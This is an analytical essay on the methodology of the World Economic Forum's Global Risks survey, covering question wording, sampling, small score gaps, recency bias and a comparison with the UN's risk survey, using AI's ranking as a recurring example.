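Risk managers usually want to know how likely a danger is and how much damage it would do. The Forum used to ask about both. For the 2017 edition, according to Zurich, respondents rated the likelihood of each risk from 1 to 7 and its impact from 1 to 5. The Forum still collected separate ratings for the 2021 edition but dropped the likelihood question a year later.

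| Edition | Likelihood | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Rated from 1 to 7 | Impact rated from 1 to 5 |
| 2021 | Rated from 1 to 5 | Impact rated from 1 to 5 |
| 2022 | No question | Respondents put nine risks in order of severity |
| 2024 to 2026 | No question | Severity rated from 1 to 7 |

For the 2022 edition, respondents chose nine of 37 risks and ranked them by the damage they could do over ten years. The World Economic Forum thought people could do this "with more confidence" than they could rate risks on a five-point scale. It also asked when each risk would become a critical threat, a question that partly overlapped with likelihood. By the 2024 edition, the Forum was using ratings again, but only for severity.

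Respondents now estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, and the wording leaves it unclear whether they should take probability into account. As a result, two people with the same beliefs about a risk can score it differently. Suppose both believe there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a global disaster within ten years. One might rate only how bad the disaster would be and give AI a 7, while the other might lower the score to 2 because the disaster is unlikely.

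The results suggest that many respondents do consider likelihood. In the 2020 edition, when the Forum asked about impact separately, weapons of mass destruction ranked second for impact. In the 2026 edition, "Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards" ranked 28th over two years, seven places below inflation. Few people would expect a nuclear war to do less damage than rising prices, so most respondents probably ranked it lower because they thought it unlikely.

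If respondents weigh both likelihood and severity when they score a risk, AI's fifth place in the ten-year ranking combines two judgements that readers can't separate. Respondents who think AI will almost certainly cause serious job losses could produce the same average score as respondents who see a small chance of catastrophe. A government would want to know which concern produced the score, because retraining programmes would help with job losses but wouldn't reduce the risk of catastrophe.

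This objection follows from the Forum's published wording. Scott, Iannuzzi Zubler and Rogach (2024), who all worked for Zurich, the Forum's partner on that year's edition, raised a related concern in *Misperceptions of Risk*. They urged readers to look at the data behind global risks, especially data on how likely those risks are.

The change also made the results less useful to researchers. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013), a study of how global risks trigger one another, used likelihood ratings for 50 risks from the Forum's 2013 edition. Severity scores can't replace those ratings, because this kind of model requires estimates of how often each risk is likely to occur.

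There is a reasonable case for asking only one question. Standard guidance on risk management calls for likelihood as well as impact, but according to *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)* (2017), expert interviews are much simpler without a separate likelihood question, and the spread of the experts' answers can reflect both likelihood and impact. The Forum already asks for 66 severity ratings, and some respondents drop out before the end. Adding likelihood for both periods would double the number of ratings. But the Forum could remove much of the ambiguity without adding a question, by telling respondents whether to rate the damage a risk would do if it happened or to factor in its likelihood.

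### Who answers

The Forum drew the respondents for its latest survey from its own networks; 38% worked in business and 56% lived in Europe or Northern America. A different mix of people might have ranked the risks differently.

The Forum's results by sector suggest that the large share of respondents from business has little effect on which risks rank highest. The Forum reports "general alignment" between sectors on the two-year outlook, and all of them saw geoeconomic confrontation and misinformation as key risks. Governments and businesses worried more about an economic downturn than other groups did, and younger respondents ranked misinformation above geoeconomic confrontation. But the Forum's charts show only the top ten risks for each group, so readers can't tell whether any sector or age group rated AI much higher or lower than its overall rank of 30th.

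Geography may matter more for AI. In the United Nations risk survey of 2024, AI and other frontier technologies were among the ten most important risks in two of seven regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia. These regions supply less than a fifth of the Forum's respondents, so the Forum's sample may have understated concern about AI worldwide. AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America in the UN's 2026 survey, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), so any such effect has probably shrunk.

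The Forum also doesn't describe any test of whether respondents know about the risks they rate. An AI safety specialist and an executive who has used a chatbot a few times count equally, and both also rate pollution, debt and infectious disease.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more specialized survey than the Forum's. It uses the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts typically answers in several rounds and sees the group's earlier answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts, using screening questions to check eligibility. They divided AI risk into 24 types, including misinformation, misuse and failures of AI systems, where the Forum has a single item. They also defined how large a financial loss would count as catastrophic. Their first threshold, $10 billion, was too low because estimates of current damage already exceeded it. The Forum gives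 respondents no comparable guide to what a score of 7 means.

Specialists have their own biases, though. People who think AI is dangerous may be more likely to study its dangers, and some of the 272 specialists nominated themselves or were recommended by colleagues. Of the 826 people invited through trackable routes, 20% completed the survey, and those with strong views may have been more willing to take part.

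A panel of AI experts also couldn't reliably compare AI with war, floods and inflation, as the Forum is trying to do, because nobody is an expert on all 33 risks. The Forum could ask specialists to rate only their own fields, but then a climate scientist's 6 and an economist's 6 might mean different things. Using the same generalists for every risk avoids that problem, but it means asking many people about subjects they know only from the news. The Forum already asks respondents for their field, so it could reduce this drawback by publishing separate results for those with expertise in technology.

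### Small differences in score

The ranking can make small differences in score look large. Over two years, AI ranked 30th with an average score of 3.50, while "Disruptions to critical infrastructure" ranked 22nd with 3.69, a gap of eight places but less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Over ten years, AI ranked fifth but scored only 0.16 points higher than societal polarization, which ranked ninth.

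A risk can even fall in the ranking while its score rises:

| Risk | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 3.50 (30th) | 5.28 (5th) |
| Societal polarization | 4.65 (3rd) | 5.12 (9th) |
| Economic downturn | 4.09 (11th) | 4.31 (24th) |

The risk of an economic downturn fell 13 places in the ranking even though its score rose slightly, because other risks' scores rose more. AI moved up because its score rose much more than the downturn's did.

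Some of the smaller gaps between scores could be due to chance. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* notes that the margins of error in the 2013 edition were between 1% and 2% of the average scores. If about 1,100 people rated AI in the 2026 edition, the spread of its scores implies a margin of roughly a tenth of a point either way. That makes the order of neighbouring risks unreliable, but is far too little to explain the difference between AI's two scores. The calculation also treats respondents as a random sample, which they are not. If the Forum's networks attract people who are unusually worried or unusually relaxed about AI, a larger sample from the same networks would not correct the error.

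The Forum publishes a chart of all 33 scores and gives exact averages for several risks in its essays, so careful readers can work out how close some of them are. The United Nations makes this easier by printing scores beside the ranks. In its 2024 survey, a new pandemic came 12th of 28 with 32.1 points, and AI and frontier technologies came 17th with 31.0, so only 1.1 points separated risks five places apart. If the Forum did the same, journalists would have less excuse for treating a rise of one place as news.

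The overlap between AI and other items, such as misinformation and cyber insecurity, is harder to fix. The United Nations has a similar problem because it lists AI separately from misinformation, cybersecurity and the power of technology companies. Merging everything that involves AI into one item would create new overlaps with war, crime and unemployment. The AI item is therefore best read as measuring only the concern about AI that respondents did not assign to other items, so total concern is probably higher.

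### Past crises and recent news

Critics also suspect that respondents give high ratings to whatever risks have been in the news. The Forum has published rankings for about two decades, long enough to compare them with some of the crises that followed.

The report's early record on finance is good, but its later results look more like a response to events than a warning about them. *Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices* lists the top five risks by impact in each edition from 2007 to 2019. A collapse in asset prices ranked first in 2007 and 2008, before the worst of the global financial crisis in the autumn of 2008. It still ranked first in 2009 and 2010, when the collapse had already happened. Fiscal crises ranked first in 2011, the year after Greece needed a bailout.

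Infectious disease is a harder test of the survey. Pandemics ranked fourth by impact in 2007 and fifth in 2008. By 2018, according to Accendo Reliability, a website on reliability engineering, infectious disease was tenth by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood. In the January 2020 edition, the top three risks were failure to act on climate change, weapons of mass destruction and biodiversity loss by impact, and extreme weather, failure to act on climate change and natural disasters by likelihood. Respondents had almost certainly answered before doctors identified the first cases of Covid-19 in December 2019, since the Forum usually runs the survey in September and October. In the 2021 edition, infectious disease ranked first by impact.

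Accendo Reliability asks whether the survey can help people prepare for risks or is "just a list of the latest bright shiny objects". Its claim that infectious disease was never in the top five between 2005 and 2019 overlooks the results for 2007 and 2008. *Flexibility and Resilience in Corporate Decision Making* is more favourable to the survey, saying that the Forum ranked pandemic risk in the top ten by impact in every edition from 2007 to 2020. On that account, respondents knew that a pandemic could be terrible but did not treat it as one of the most pressing dangers just before one arrived.

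Many large companies did worse than the Forum at recognising the risk of epidemics. In *Majority of Fortune 500 Companies in 2018 Did Not Recognize Risk*, MacDonald, Endres-Dighe and colleagues (2021) examined the annual filings of the largest American companies and found that most did not mention epidemics as a risk. The comparison is somewhat generous to the Forum, because its respondents were given a list that included infectious disease, while the companies had to think of it themselves. Still, this is an advantage of surveys with a fixed list, because they make people consider dangers they might otherwise forget.

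Scott and colleagues at Zurich point out that infectious disease fell from sixth place in 2022 to 19th in the ten-year ranking of 2024 and 23rd in the two-year ranking. European Commission data on the risk of epidemics changed little over the same period. Scott and colleagues attribute the fall to recency bias, the tendency to think something more likely because it has just happened. They worry that leaders will forget what they learned from Covid-19. They also say that weapons of mass destruction are now overlooked in a similar way, although neither the weapons nor the motives for using them have diminished.

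The Forum switched from ranking nine risks to rating all of them, so the drop from sixth to 19th compares two different measures, and part of both falls may come from the switch. The European Commission's index combines past outbreaks with countries' vulnerability and capacity to cope, and may miss a new kind of pathogen. But in United Nations surveys, the perceived importance of new pandemics and other biological risks also fell between 2024 and 2026, by more than that of any other risk. Fading memories of Covid-19 probably explain at least some of this decline.

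Survey respondents are sometimes right to react to the news. Geoeconomic confrontation rose to first place after a year of tariffs and trade disputes, which were good evidence about the following two years. Recency bias is a problem when concern changes but the danger doesn't. For epidemics, researchers can check for this by comparing concern with records of past outbreaks. They have no comparable record for the worst harms people expect from AI, so a rise in concern could reflect either better information or more news coverage. AI's ten-year rank has at least been steady since the 2024 edition, despite a great deal of news about AI.

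### The Forum's defence

The Forum generally responds to critics that it measures perceptions and, in the words of the 2026 preface, "does not offer predictions". Taken at face value, this answers the complaint that respondents failed to foresee Covid-19, because the Forum never promised that they would.

Perceptions are also worth measuring for their own sake. The United Nations defends its own survey by arguing that perceptions affect which risks governments and companies act on, and whether people support the resulting policies. According to allAfrica, the UN also warns in its report that risks can fall in the ranking because they have become less visible rather than less dangerous, and that neglected risks often lose funding. A survey can reveal that kind of neglect only if someone compares it with other evidence, as Scott and colleagues did for epidemics.

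The defence doesn't address the objections about wording and sampling, because a survey of perceptions still needs a question that respondents understand in the same way and a clear account of whose perceptions it measures. The survey is also partly predictive, since the current-year question asks respondents for a forecast, even if the Forum does not endorse their answers.

### Comparison with the United Nations survey

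The United Nations published its second Global Risk Report in September 2026. It surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries on 28 risks. The Forum surveyed about as many people, from similar backgrounds, including government, business and civil society. The two surveys differ mainly in their questions. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), respondents to the United Nations survey rated how likely each risk was, how severe it would be, how soon it might happen and how ready international institutions were to deal with it. In the 2024 edition, the United Nations combined likelihood and severity into a single measure of importance.

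Both surveys show growing concern about AI, though the sharp rise in the UN's results is clearer evidence of this than AI's one-place rise in the Forum's severity rankings. The UN's respondents, like the Forum's, expect that much of the harm is still to come. In the UN's 2024 survey, 42% of respondents expected serious harm from AI and frontier technologies to begin within one to seven years, the highest figure for any risk in that period.

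In 2024, AI placed 17th in the United Nations' ranking of 28 risks by importance, but sixth in the Forum's ten-year ranking. Differences between the two lists can explain some of the gap. The United Nations groups AI with other frontier technologies in a single item, and the Forum's respondents ranked those other technologies much lower than AI. The United Nations' measure of importance is also not tied to a ten-year period.

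The UN's 2026 survey asked how well prepared international institutions were for each risk, which the Forum's rankings do not show. Respondents ranked AI and frontier technologies 24th of 28 for preparedness, ahead of only four other risks. A moderate risk may deserve more attention than a more severe one that institutions already handle well.

Agreement between the surveys makes it less likely that concern about AI results from the Forum's networks or the wording of its questions. The agreement is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because both groups of respondents have similar jobs and probably follow much of the same news. If the news exaggerates or neglects a risk, both groups may misjudge it in the same way. For example, infectious disease fell in both surveys after Covid-19, although another pandemic had not become less likely as a result.
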